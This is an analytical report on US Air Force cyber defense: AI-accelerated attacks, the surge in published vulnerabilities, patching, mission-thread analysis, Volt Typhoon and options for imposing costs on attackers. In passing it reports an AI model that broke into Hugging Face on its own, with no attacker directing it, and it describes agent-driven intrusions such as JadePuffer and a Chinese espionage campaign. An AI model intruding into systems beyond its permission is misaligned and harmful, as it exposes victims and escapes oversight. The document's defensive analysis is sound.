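CSIS accepts that AI makes attacks faster, cheaper and more accessible, but thinks it helps mid-level attackers more than novices. Novices often cannot recognize mistakes in a model's output, and criminal AI tools, including one that sells for as little as $300, often do less than advertised. Mid-level attackers know enough to check the output and previously lacked only the people and time to work at scale. CSIS puts the ransomware group Akira and North Korea in this category. If CSIS is right, Hensley is wrong to divide attackers into states and non-state actors, because what they gain from AI depends on whether they can tell good output from bad.

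JadePuffer is mixed evidence on whether AI-enabled attacks still need a skilled operator. The agent found and fixed several of its own errors, which reduces that need. But neither the agent nor the operator dealt with the unsaved encryption key, a mistake that anyone experienced in ransomware would probably have caught.

CSIS also says that AI has only refined what leading states could already do. It cites a piece of Russian malware with AI built in, which the security company CrowdStrike judged to be no more effective or sophisticated as a result. The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 is a better guide to what experts gain. Guru and colleagues gave it the maximum risk score of 100, although dozens of medium-risk accounts used a comparable number of techniques. The campaign stood out because the group had built software around the model that let the model link the stages of an attack by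 itself, so the group could use ordinary methods on many targets with little human work. This may matter more to the Air Force than anything novices can do, because its most likely serious opponents are states.

Other skeptics doubt that attackers want the sophisticated abilities. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) wrote in September that there was little evidence of attackers routinely using AI to create exploits for unknown vulnerabilities. Old vulnerabilities still worked well enough, so attackers had no reason to do the extra work. But Sanabria expected criminals to adopt AI quickly if it became able to do the whole job.

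In early autumn, the researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been released as an open-weight model in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that little seemed to have changed in the month or so since its release. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by the argument but admits he is nervous about it, and he doubts that "fine" is the right word for the expensive changes software companies now face. A few months without a disaster is weak evidence, since attackers need time to adopt a new tool and victims often take a long time to notice a break-in.

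The skeptics' views on autonomy have held up less well. The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks on their own, and that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack. Tests have since made the first finding out of date. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April, and AISI reported in December that two OpenAI models had solved the much harder Zero Energy without human help. The second finding, about real attacks, has held up better. JadePuffer comes closest to contradicting it, but a person launched that attack and may have supplied the key credentials. The model that broke into Hugging Face in July acted alone, but no attacker had sent it.

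After Mythos Preview was announced in April, CSIS found it somewhat reassuring that only selected companies could use it. The release of GLM-5.3 about four months later removed that reassurance.

### Was nobody talking about frontier AI?

Hensley's remark that nobody had been talking about frontier AI models six months earlier is not literally true. AISI has tracked the hacking abilities of frontier models since 2023, and Anthropic disclosed the Chinese espionage campaign in November 2025. Gambit described the Mexican intrusions in a blog post on 24 February 2026, six months and two days before the speech.

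Hensley had also heard a version of the warning in person on the 2025 panel, where Charleen Laughlin named adversaries' use of AI as the greatest potential disruptor. She said that American forces, which were adopting AI more responsibly, would be unable to keep up. She was speaking of AI in general, not frontier models. The moderator next asked Hensley how he would spend another million dollars, and he chose to replace outdated hardware and software.

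His claim that the capability is "rather recent" has better support. AISI counts the April 2026 results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, and they came less than five months before he spoke.

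## Harden: watching networks and fixing weaknesses

The first line of effort is daily network defense: monitoring, responding to break-ins and hunting for intruders. Neither Breaking Defense nor Guzman lists patching as part of it, but hardening a network is difficult without patching.

### From alert to repair

The command has not published its procedures, but Hensley has described what each group of defenders does in enough detail to work through a hypothetical case. Suppose an intruder uses a stolen password to log in to a logistics server at three in the morning and starts copying files to a second machine.

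A sensor on the network records the traffic. It raises an alert because the account is rarely active at that hour or rarely moves so much data, though it cannot detect that the password is stolen. The alert goes to a cybersecurity service provider (CSSP), where an analyst decides whether this is a break-in or a supply clerk on a night shift. Other cases start without an alert, from intelligence that somebody is trying to get in. If the analyst suspects an intruder, the CSSP begins its response, which would normally mean locking the account and disconnecting the server.

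By then the intruder may have reached other machines and could use a single overlooked foothold to get back in. So the command calls in a cyber protection team (CPT), a "cyber SWAT team" with specialized equipment. The team traces the intruder from machine to machine, removes all of the intruder's access and hardens the network against a repeat. In this case, the team would change passwords, rebuild machines and patch any vulnerabilities the intruder used. The CSSP then goes back to watching the network.

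A careful intruder might never set off the first alert. Breaking Defense explained in 2025 that Volt Typhoon used legitimate tools already on its victims' systems, a technique known as living off the land. In sensor data, this can look like an administrator's work. CPTs therefore also need to hunt on networks where no sensor has raised an alert.

### Why the defenders sat in separate wings

The CSSPs are in the 688th Cyberspace Wing and the CPTs are in the 67th. Hensley's only explanation is that the Air Force used to see their work as "different mission sets". The split probably also reflects their history, since CPTs belong to the force that the military services built for US Cyber Command, while monitoring grew out of running the Air Force's own network.

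The separation is most likely to cause trouble when one group hands an incident to the other. Both groups respond to incidents. Hensley assigned that job to the CSSPs in 2025 and, according to Breaking Defense, to the CPTs in a 2026 speech. An intruder can spread while they work out whose case it is or explain the network to a team that has just arrived.

Hensley proposed coordinating the two groups without merging the wings, and the command has not said what that would change from day to day. The most plausible gain is a faster exchange of information between them. A CPT that had seen the CSSP's records before it arrived would know where to start looking. The CSSP could turn what the team learned about the intruder into new detection rules and use them at other bases as well.

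Coordination would do little about the shortage of people. When the moderator of the 2025 panel asked Hensley how he would spend an imaginary million dollars, he said he would first replace old equipment and then give the CSSPs more resources. He said the Air Force keeps adding computerized, networked equipment for them to protect.

### Too few sensors and too many alerts

Hensley told the same panel that the Air Force was installing three tiers of sensors at all its bases. Tier one protects the base as a whole, and tier three uses smaller sensors to protect individual weapon systems and command-and-control platforms. He did not describe tier two.

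The tiers make up for each other's limitations. A sensor at the edge of a base can detect traffic entering and leaving, but may miss an intruder who moves between two machines inside. A sensor on a weapon system can detect what happens there, but the Air Force would need a great many of them. Hensley asked whether the command knew its networks well enough to put its limited sensors in the right places. The command therefore has to decide which networks matter most before it places them.

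More sensors also mean more data. In September 2024, Hensley told C4ISRNET that his organization received around 2.5 million alerts of possible compromises a day, or about 29 every second. It had powerful computers to process them, but much of the work still involved a person. If each analyst spent one minute per alert and worked an eight-hour shift without a break, reading them all would take about 5,200 analysts every day. The command obviously did not work that way, so software must have discarded or grouped most of the alerts before anyone saw them, at the risk of discarding a real compromise.

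This figure is more than two years old and predates many of the sensors Hensley described in 2025. Both times, he ruled out solving the problem with more staff, saying it was not possible to "mass our way out of this". He wanted a data strategy instead, in which software does the first sorting and people analyze what is left. Graham (2026) reports in *‘We have to throw technology at the cyber problem,’ Pentagon CIO says* that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, took a similar view in September 2026. The Army has gone further and mapped out an entire CPT made of AI agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

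### Equipment that no longer gets patches

When a manufacturer ends support for a product, it stops making patches, and every known vulnerability in the product stays open. Hensley compared this to a wide-open hole in a security gate. He also worried that outdated hardware would be too slow for a war with China.

The imaginary million dollars would have paid for about one nine-thousandth of the estimated $9 billion cost of replacing such equipment. That estimate dates from about 2023, and Hensley gave no newer one. The cost could have risen or fallen since then, because the services replace some equipment every year while other products reach the end of their support.

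AI makes this equipment more dangerous to keep. When a manufacturer patches the current version of a product, the patch can show attackers where the same flaw lies in an older version that will never be patched. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers think attackers may already be using AI to compare patches and product versions for this purpose. Ament, Edelman and Barry's experiment suggests that AI can do this, since an open-weight model turned Firefox's published fixes into a working attack.

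### A hundred thousand vulnerabilities

Supported products have the opposite problem: they suddenly have far more flaws to fix. The standard public catalog of vulnerabilities is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for the year by the afternoon of 13 November 2026. Another count was slightly lower, at 97,664 the next morning, and gave 48,150 for all of 2025. That is about 132 new vulnerabilities a day in 2025 and more than 300 a day in 2026.

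Even halfway through 2026, forecasters did not expect so many CVEs. On 1 July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported a forecast of roughly 66,000 for the year, already 46% above the forecasters' original figure. The monthly total then passed 10,000 in both July and August, about double January's 5,045.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributes some of it to VulnCheck and the software platform GitHub adding old records to the catalog. The share of entries rated critical has roughly halved as the total has grown, according to Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026), so the number of critical vulnerabilities may have hardly changed.

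Microsoft's monthly patches are the clearest example for an organization that runs on Windows. In *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, Hinton (2026) gives figures from Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco. Microsoft averaged about 100 vulnerability advisories a month before June. It issued 975 in September and 1,415 in October, of which 85 were critical. Attackers had already exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October ones.

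These numbers overstate the work of installing patches, because Microsoft bundles many fixes into a single update and an administrator does not have to install 1,415 patches one by one. But a larger update changes more code and is more likely to break something that a weapon system or logistics program relies on, so testing updates before installing them probably takes more work.

### How many do attackers use?

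VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of these flaws and calls that share stable. If the share holds, doubling the total would also double the number exploited, from about 670 (1.4% of 48,150) to about 1,400 (1.4% of 100,222).

VulnCheck's own catalog shows a smaller rise from 2025, of about 54%. It had 1,363 exploited vulnerabilities for 2026 by mid-November, while VulnCheck (2026) had added 884 in 2025, well above 670. The share fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026).

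The doubling does appear within 2026, when the share was steady. VulnCheck identified 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities from January to June, or about 80 a month. If its November total was counted the same way, it identified nearly 870 more in the next four and a half months, or more than 190 a month.

Other catalogs also show exploitation growing more slowly than discovery. Talos found that published vulnerabilities rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) list of exploited vulnerabilities rose 37%. Google, whose count is much narrower, found 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025. All of these catalogs miss undetected attacks.

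So far, the flaws that AI finds seem to be about as useful to attackers as any others. VulnCheck traced 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3% (*State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, 2026).

Attackers are also exploiting vulnerabilities faster. The median time from a vulnerability's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. They move much faster once somebody publishes working exploit code. The security company CrowdStrike found that 88% of attacks for which such code was available began within 48 hours of its release.

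### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

The Air Force can't install a patch until someone writes it. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic reports some of the findings to the maintainers of open-source projects, many of whom are volunteers, and keeps a public ledger of what happens to those reports.

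Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, counted 217 vulnerabilities marked as fixed in the ledger as of 2 November, and another 4,866 that maintainers had received but that were not marked as fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). That is about one fix for every 23 reports. In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added 4,613 entries and marked only 15 more as fixed, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026).

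Garrity is harsher when he compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which he says looks like a "staggering failure". That comparison is unfair because most of the findings are candidates that nobody has checked, and maintainers cannot fix flaws they haven't heard about. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

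The ledger also misses some fixes. VulnCheck had found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can use Mythos to find flaws in their own products and patch them quietly, and these fixes never reach the ledger. At the end of November, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave a newer count of 629 confirmed patches out of 5,087 reported vulnerabilities, or about 12%. Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, so it is hard to tell how much of this increase is new work. On either count, the great majority of reported flaws had no confirmed fix.

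The delay comes mostly from people having to check what the AI reports. Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. It now offers maintainers a tool that lets them request scans and do the checking themselves. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 such reports by early November. They judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six low severity.

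Organizations with enough engineers can keep up with bug fixes much better. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, connected Anthropic's models to its existing test system and found and fixed 271 bugs for a single release. So the backlog of unfixed bugs is probably worst in software that many products depend on but few people are paid to maintain.

Leaving flaws unfixed is riskier when many people are searching for them with similar tools. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, meaning flaws already recorded elsewhere, rose from 2 in early September to 1,670 in early November. If other defenders can find the same flaws independently, so can attackers. Anthropic gives software makers a fixed period to repair a flaw before it publishes the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this period from 90 days to 30 for serious vulnerabilities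 and 45 for the rest. Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the change, which takes effect in 2027, was made because AI makes rediscovery more likely. If makers meet the shorter deadline, attackers will have less time to find the same flaw before a patch exists. But if a maker misses it, customers will be exposed sooner, because the details will be public while the flaw is still open.

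### Choosing what to patch

If roughly one vulnerability in 70 is ever exploited, the Air Force could avoid most of the danger by quickly patching just those. But they are hard to identify in advance, because a flaw enters the catalogs of exploited vulnerabilities only after attackers have used it.

A directive that CISA issued in June 2026 prioritizes flaws based on whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are known to be using the flaw, whether they could fully automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. In the worst cases, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. CISA's directives bind civilian agencies and do not cover the military's own systems, but the Air Force could use the same criteria. It would first need an accurate list of what is on its networks, but when Hensley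 talked about placing sensors, he was unsure whether the Air Force knew what was there.

Speed matters more than the size of the backlog. According to VulnCheck, attackers used 23% of the vulnerabilities exploited in the first half of 2026 on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025. For those, patching came too late for at least some victims. For the other 77%, a defender who had a patch and installed it between publication and the first known attack would have been safe from that flaw. Many organizations take too long to patch. An October headline in Infosecurity Magazine said the rating company Moody's had found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, slightly longer than the 80-day median for attackers. Hensley has not said how long the Air Force takes.

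Patching would also have stopped or slowed many of the AI-enabled attacks seen so far. The JadePuffer agent got in through a vulnerability that had been public for years, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the attackers behind the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks had exploited no new weaknesses. However, patching does nothing about stolen passwords, and little against a state that has found a flaw and kept it secret.

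Monitoring has to cover what patching cannot, including flaws that nobody has fixed yet. It is a weaker protection than patching because it works only after an intruder has done something visible, and only if a sensor is in the right place and a person or program picks out the right alert. The two jobs also compete for the same experts, so prioritizing patches well can free time for hunting for intruders.

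Talos expects the surge in vulnerabilities to level off once AI has worked through the old code. If that happens, software makers could begin to catch up. That would not help the equipment behind the $9 billion bill, because every flaw AI finds in it will stay open until the Air Force replaces it.

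## Deliberate defense: choosing what to protect first

The Air Force has far more systems than it can watch closely or repair promptly. The purpose of the second line of effort, deliberate defense, is to decide which to protect first. Hensley's examples were global logistics, critical infrastructure and the communications that control nuclear forces.

### Why the Air Force has to rank its systems

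In *Ensuring U.S. Air Force Operations During Cyber Attacks Against Combat Support Systems*, Snyder, Hart and colleagues (2015) at RAND, a nonprofit research organization, studied attacks on combat support alone, the functions that keep fighting units supplied and working. The Air Force divided these functions among 25 communities, which relied on hundreds of information systems. The researchers concluded that analyzing every possible attack on all of these systems was impractical, and that the results would be obsolete before anyone finished. They proposed identifying the systems that had the highest risk of attack and whose failure would hurt operations fastest. By that standard, a fuel system would probably outrank a payroll system, because a fuel shortage would disrupt operations long before missed pay did.

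Ranking what to protect is also necessary because there are too few defenders. Gen. Joshua Rudd, who heads US Cyber Command, told senators that the military's cyber forces meet their readiness standards but are "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment" (Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*). His command works with the regional combatant commands to identify the most important parts of the network, and uses the results to set priorities for the services' defenders. Hensley's list therefore probably reflects the combatant commands' needs as well as the Air Force's.

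On the 2025 panel, Hensley based his choices on what China has learned from studying the American military for more than 30 years. China knows that the United States depends on moving forces over long distances, which makes logistics networks a target. It also knows that the United States would have the upper hand in a nuclear escalation, so it has reason to look for weaknesses in nuclear communications. In the AFA transcript, he applies the same reasoning to satellite control networks and long-range targeting. Neither appears in the published accounts of his 2026 list, though he may have meant that list only as examples.

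He has not said how the three named priorities rank. "Critical infrastructure" is also a very broad category that includes power stations and waterworks owned by others, so naming it does little to narrow the choice.

### Tracing one mission

Mission thread defense, which protects everything a single mission depends on, offers a way to narrow what to protect. The Air Force has worked on it for about a decade. Skowronski (2016) reported that the service had begun mapping mission threads over the previous year with help from RAND and MITRE, both nonprofit research organizations. By 2021 it was also building "mission defense teams" to protect particular missions and installations, according to Defense News (2021).

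The command has not published its method, but RAND has published one. In *Cyber Mission Thread Analysis*, Snyder, Bodine-Baron and colleagues (2022) advise analysts to describe the mission first without mentioning any systems, then add the systems that support each step, and investigate in detail only the ones most critical to success. The whole analysis should take no more than a few months.

Take an invented mission in which a tanker aircraft has to refuel a bomber over the ocean at four in the morning:

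| What has to happen | What it depends on | Who runs that |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody assigns a tanker and a crew | Scheduling software | An Air Force operations office |
| Ground staff fill the tanker | Fuel pumps and their controllers | The base's fuel unit |
| The base keeps working through the night | Electricity | A local utility |
| The crew learns where to meet the bomber | A data link | A communications unit |

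On a list of important networks, the data link and the scheduling software would probably be near the top, while the fuel pumps might appear under building maintenance or not at all. Suppose the backup generators supply the command post and the runway lights but not the pumps, because a contractor moved the fuel depot some years ago. The power office knows what its generators supply, and the fuel unit knows that its pumps work, but nobody notices that the pumps lack backup power until someone traces the mission from the tanker back to the electricity supply.

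Simple arithmetic shows why the gap matters. Suppose the software, the electricity and the data link each have a 99% chance of surviving an attack, and the pumps have a 50% chance. The flight needs all four, so its chance of going ahead is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.5, or about 49%. Making the first three invulnerable would raise that only to 50%, whereas raising the pumps to 90% would bring it to 87%. (This assumes that the four fail independently, which is a simplification, since a power cut would also stop the pumps.)

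Snyder and colleagues (2022) also warn of two weaknesses that ordinary safety engineering tends to miss. The first is that spare parts protect well against breakdowns but poorly against hackers, because a second pump with the same controller has the same vulnerability. The second is that a mission can fail even when every component works. For example, an intruder who changed the meeting time in the scheduling software could cause the tanker to miss the aircraft it was meant to refuel.

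Hensley advises every unit to have alternate, contingency and emergency plans for when communications go down. The warning about spares also applies to these plans, because a backup helps against an attack only if it doesn't share the flaw that brought down the original.

Exercises could expose such problems before a war, but they often don't test communications. Brig. Gen. Joy Kaczor, an Air Staff officer responsible for communications and cyber systems, complained on the 2025 panel that planners "white card" communications, meaning they assume the communications work.

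### Electricity from outside the fence

The invented mission depends on a power company off the base. Hensley said if somebody attacked the public utilities, bases would have "a week, maybe two weeks" of generator power to keep missions going. He did not say what sets that limit or how much it varies from base to base. Utilities own and operate many of these systems even on the bases, according to Breaking Defense.

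A long power cut would also cause problems that generators cannot fix. Tudor (2025), of the Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory, told a House committee that energy, telecommunications, transportation and water systems are "deeply interdependent". A base could therefore lose its water and outside communications while its generators were still running, and might struggle to get more fuel for them. In *Operational Preparation of the Homeland*, Morales Torres (2026), an Air Force cyber specialist, suggests planning delivery routes for generator fuel in advance, with police escorts. Morales Torres thinks power and communications matter most because every other function of a base depends on them.

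### Volt Typhoon

Concern about utilities grew out of Volt Typhoon's intrusions into critical infrastructure, which American agencies confirmed in February 2024. In a joint statement published by TSA (2024), the agencies said the evidence strongly suggested that China was preparing destructive attacks to "impede military readiness" in a crisis. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, the victims included organizations in Guam, a US territory in the western Pacific with major American bases, and the group's behavior did not fit traditional espionage.

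The intrusions are well established, but their purpose is inferred from the group's choice of targets and what it did once inside. Microsoft, which publicly described the group in 2023, had only medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis (Bamber and Shelley (2026), in *Major Cyber Incident*). China denies any involvement. Hensley thinks the group is probably preparing for a conflict over Taiwan.

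Later evidence fits that reading. The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* reports that Dragos, an OT security company, found that in 2025 the group went beyond stealing data from office networks and interacted directly with devices connected to OT networks. That kind of access is more useful for sabotage than for ordinary spying.

The campaign has outlasted attempts to stop it. Kapko (2026) reports in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* that Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen, has notified hundreds of victims, including defense contractors and water and energy organizations. The group keeps replacing the compromised devices it works through, so the authorities have no single network to take down. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta,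 2026) cites sources who said the campaign had also affected Energy Department facilities.

No published evidence suggests that Volt Typhoon needed AI to get in, so there would still be reason to protect utilities even if Hensley were wrong about frontier AI.

### Helping utilities defend themselves

Private companies own more than 85% of American critical infrastructure, and no standing authority lets the Department of War take control of their networks, as Morales Torres points out. So 16th Air Force has been negotiating cooperative research and development agreements with utilities near important bases.

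Some of these agreements let the Air Force warn a utility about intruders in its network. Others cover sharing methods for removing them. The most ambitious let the Air Force put its own sensors on the utility's systems and monitor them continuously, which Hensley called "trickier" because the Department of Homeland Security has responsibilities and authorities there. He has not said how many utilities have signed or how many have accepted sensors.

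Hensley proposes using the National Guard to get around the legal problem. Air National Guard cyber units can serve under federal authority (Title 10 of the US Code) or under Title 32, which leaves them under their governor's control. They also tend to know the local utilities. In July 2026, the Guard's annual Cyber Shield exercise focused on the electric grid and brought more than 1,000 people from 44 states and territories and 23 countries to Arkansas, according to the War Department's *Large-Scale Cybersecurity Exercise Focuses on Operational Technology* (2026).

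Besides permission, Morales Torres describes a problem of translation. Military intelligence describes how an attacker behaves, often in classified reports, while a power company measures its security against a list of compliance standards. Morales Torres believes existing authorities are enough but that the two sides lack regular contact. Another 2026 essay, published by Air University, the Air Force's center for professional military education, puts more weight on authority, arguing that no current doctrine joins military and civilian defenders in a single system with powers delegated in advance. The second argument is stronger against a fast intruder, because regular contact helps little if defenders must still wait for permission to act.

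Cyber Command has similar partnerships with more than 100 companies, which voluntarily exchange information with it. Congress has also changed the law to let the command sign research agreements with partners in territories such as Guam. The Air Force makes the same appeal to companies abroad. At a forum in Poland in May 2026, Brig. Gen. Jason Christman, who leads 16th Air Force's work on operational technology (OT), told companies that because they support military mobilization, "you're a valid target in the eyes of the enemy" (Coombs (2026), in *Owning the Cyber Battlespace*). The commander of Poland's cyber force hosted him, and officers from Switzerland, Romania, Singapore and the Czech Republic joined the panel.

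### Training people to defend machinery

Defending OT takes different skills from defending office computers. An analyst can disconnect a suspicious laptop with little disruption, but disconnecting a fuel pump's controller may stop the flow of fuel. The threat is current. Guzman notes that CISA saw malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems in July 2026 alone.

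The qualification standard, which took only two months to produce, is meant for all the services, so that Army and Air Force defenders would learn the same things. That speed is little indication of how well defenders are trained. The command has not said how many people have met the standard or when the planned school will open.

McGovern's *16th AF, Cyber Mission Force partners lean forward to protect critical infrastructure* describes a two-week course at the Joint Electric Power Range at Fort Carson, Colorado, where military and civilian students learned to operate power equipment and hunt for intruders on it. For the first time, the course included a simulated attacker as well as defenders. The lead trainer is also a security researcher at Idaho National Laboratory, one of the Department of Energy laboratories helping the military with industrial control systems. Graduates are supposed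 to defend the military's electrical systems and help civilian utilities "when called upon". Later courses may cover water, communications and transportation.

### What ranking leaves exposed

When defenders rank what to protect first, attackers can look for targets near the bottom of the list. Volt Typhoon spent about 300 days inside the network of LELWD, a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, that would hardly have made a list of the most important American power companies. The group was after data on operating procedures and the layout of the energy grid, according to SecurityWeek.

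Some neglected targets may never recover. Rob Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, told reporters that several of the largest electricity companies can find and remove Volt Typhoon, but many water utilities will never be able to. He expects part of the country's infrastructure to stay compromised.

AI probably makes it riskier to rank what to protect. A group with a limited number of skilled hackers also has to set priorities, and may skip a small utility because it isn't worth a month of a hacker's time. If AI agents do most of the hacking, as they did in the Chinese espionage campaign against about 30 organizations, the group can try many more minor targets.

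Mission tracing solves part of this problem. It can move a fuel pump to the top of the list when an important flight depends on it. But it covers only the systems a mission needs, and an intruder can use any connected system. For example, no mission needs the computer that takes bookings at the base gym, but if that computer shares a network with the pump controllers, an intruder can start there and reach the pumps by lateral movement. Analysts could add such connections to their maps, but that would take much more work, and barriers between network zones would address the problem more directly.

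The maps also go out of date. Snyder and colleagues recommend separating the stable part of an analysis from the part that needs regular updating. A tanker will still need fuel decades from now, but the model of the pump controller may change with the next contract. Even one narrowly defined mission uses a vast number of systems. The command has not said which missions it has traced or how often it checks the results.

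Maps of what missions depend on have bigger gaps outside the base. According to Morales Torres, no organization keeps a single map showing both which power grids, telecommunications companies and water systems each military function depends on and where adversaries have already broken in. Even with a perfect map, a small water utility would still lack the staff to hunt for Volt Typhoon. If Lee is right that some utilities will stay compromised, the missions that rely on them need a way to continue without them.

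## Proactive cost imposition: making attacks expensive

The first two lines of effort aim to make attacks fail, while the third aims to make them expensive. Hensley and his command have described the third in different ways.

According to Breaking Defense, Hensley described proactive cost imposition in Montgomery by asking what the command could do to "message" its adversaries, to confuse them, to divert them so that they waste their time, and finally "to attack them for attacking us". The written summary that Guzman published eight days later describes denying adversaries time, access and freedom of maneuver by "rapidly detecting, disrupting, and mitigating malicious activity", and does not mention any of the actions Hensley listed.

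Guzman's version requires only the Air Force's own networks. It is hard to distinguish from the first line, since airmen who find and remove an intruder quickly are already doing both. Hensley's version would also need people to build decoys, people to decide what to tell an adversary, and hackers with orders to enter foreign systems.

Public sources do not show which version the plan contains. Hensley was asking what the command could do, which is weaker evidence than a list of what it will do. But a public affairs office has good reasons to leave attacks out of a press release. The two accounts are also fairly close, because defenders can confuse and divert an intruder inside their own network, and only the attack clearly requires leaving it.

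Senior officials have argued for both kinds of action. In April 2026 Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's top cyber policy official, told a House committee that the department would turn its most important networks into "hostile terrain" (Sutton, 2026, *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*). She also said that a "purely defensive posture is no longer sufficient".

### Five ways to raise an attacker's costs

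The command has not published a list of methods or said who approves them, so the last column of this table is partly inferred from the general rules for US military operations.

| Method | What the attacker loses | Who would probably approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Early eviction | Access, and the way in if defenders close it | Commanders responsible for the network |
| Decoys | Time and concealment | Commanders responsible for the network |
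| False information | Trust in what they have stolen | Network commanders for a fake password, higher officials for a fake war plan |
| Public attribution | Secrecy, and tools that others can now recognize | Several government agencies together |
| Action outside US networks | Servers, accounts and tools | The president or the secretary of war, through US Cyber Command |

Evicting an attacker early does little to slow them down if defenders only disconnect one machine, because the attacker can come back the same way. It slows them down much more if defenders also change the stolen password or fix the vulnerability. But eviction also alerts the intruder that they were detected, so defenders sometimes wait in order to learn what the intruder wants and where else they have access.

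A decoy is a fake machine, file or password that no legitimate user has a reason to use. An intruder who uses one wastes time and sets off an alert that is more reliable than most. Reliable alerts could be valuable to a command that was receiving about 2.5 million alerts a day in 2024.

False information goes further, since it is meant to make the attacker act on something untrue. A fake maintenance schedule, for example, might lead a foreign planner to expect tankers at the wrong base. It could also mislead American staff who come across it, which is one reason a deception on this scale would probably need approval from someone above the network's defenders.

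Public attribution means naming the attacker, usually along with technical details that help other victims find the same intruder. American agencies did this jointly when they described Volt Typhoon in February 2024. Cyber Command does something similar after "hunt forward" missions, in which its teams look for intruders on other countries' networks at their invitation. Rudd counts more than two dozen such missions in 2025 and says they often lead to the public release of malware samples, which frustrates the operations of authoritarian governments. AI probably makes it easier for attackers to recover from these releases, because an agent can help rewrite a tool that defenders have learned to recognize.

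The last method is attacking the attackers, which Hensley raised. This could mean disabling the servers they work from, deleting stolen data or locking them out of their own accounts.

### Who may hit back

US joint doctrine classifies defensive cyberspace operations mainly by where they take place. The 2018 edition of Joint Publication 3-12, the military's manual on cyberspace operations, calls work inside the defended network "internal defensive measures". These include hunting for intruders and taking active countermeasures against them. "Response actions" take place outside the defended network, without permission from the owner of the affected system. They require a properly coordinated military order, and some could do enough damage to count as a use of force.

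Everything in Guzman's summary fits within internal defensive measures, and so do decoys on Air Force networks. Hensley is responsible for those networks but shares authority over them. The Department of War Cyber Defense Command, a Cyber Command headquarters, directs defense across the department's networks. HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* describes a June 2026 presidential memorandum that also lets the director of the National Security Agency issue emergency directives for the government's most sensitive systems. Rudd holds that post and also commands Cyber Command.

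Hunt forward missions don't fit neatly into either category. They take place outside American networks, but with the owner's consent.

The main statute for response actions is Section 394 of Title 10 of the US Code. It requires the secretary to prepare for military cyber operations and to conduct them "when appropriately authorized to do so". In the same section, Congress affirmed that these can include operations short of hostilities, for purposes such as protecting forces and deterring an enemy. Such operations are therefore a legitimate military job, but each one still needs authorization. In a separate 2018 provision, Congress said that the president and the secretary may direct Cyber Command to act against an active, continuing campaign of cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. That provision doesn't mention criminals or activists.

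Presidential policy determines how an operation gets approved. National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, signed in August 2018, established a review and approval process for offensive cyber operations, as the law firm Wiley notes in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*. It allowed the president to delegate some decisions to the secretary instead of sending each one through a long interagency review. The text is classified, so outsiders cannot check what it now permits or how far later guidance has changed it.

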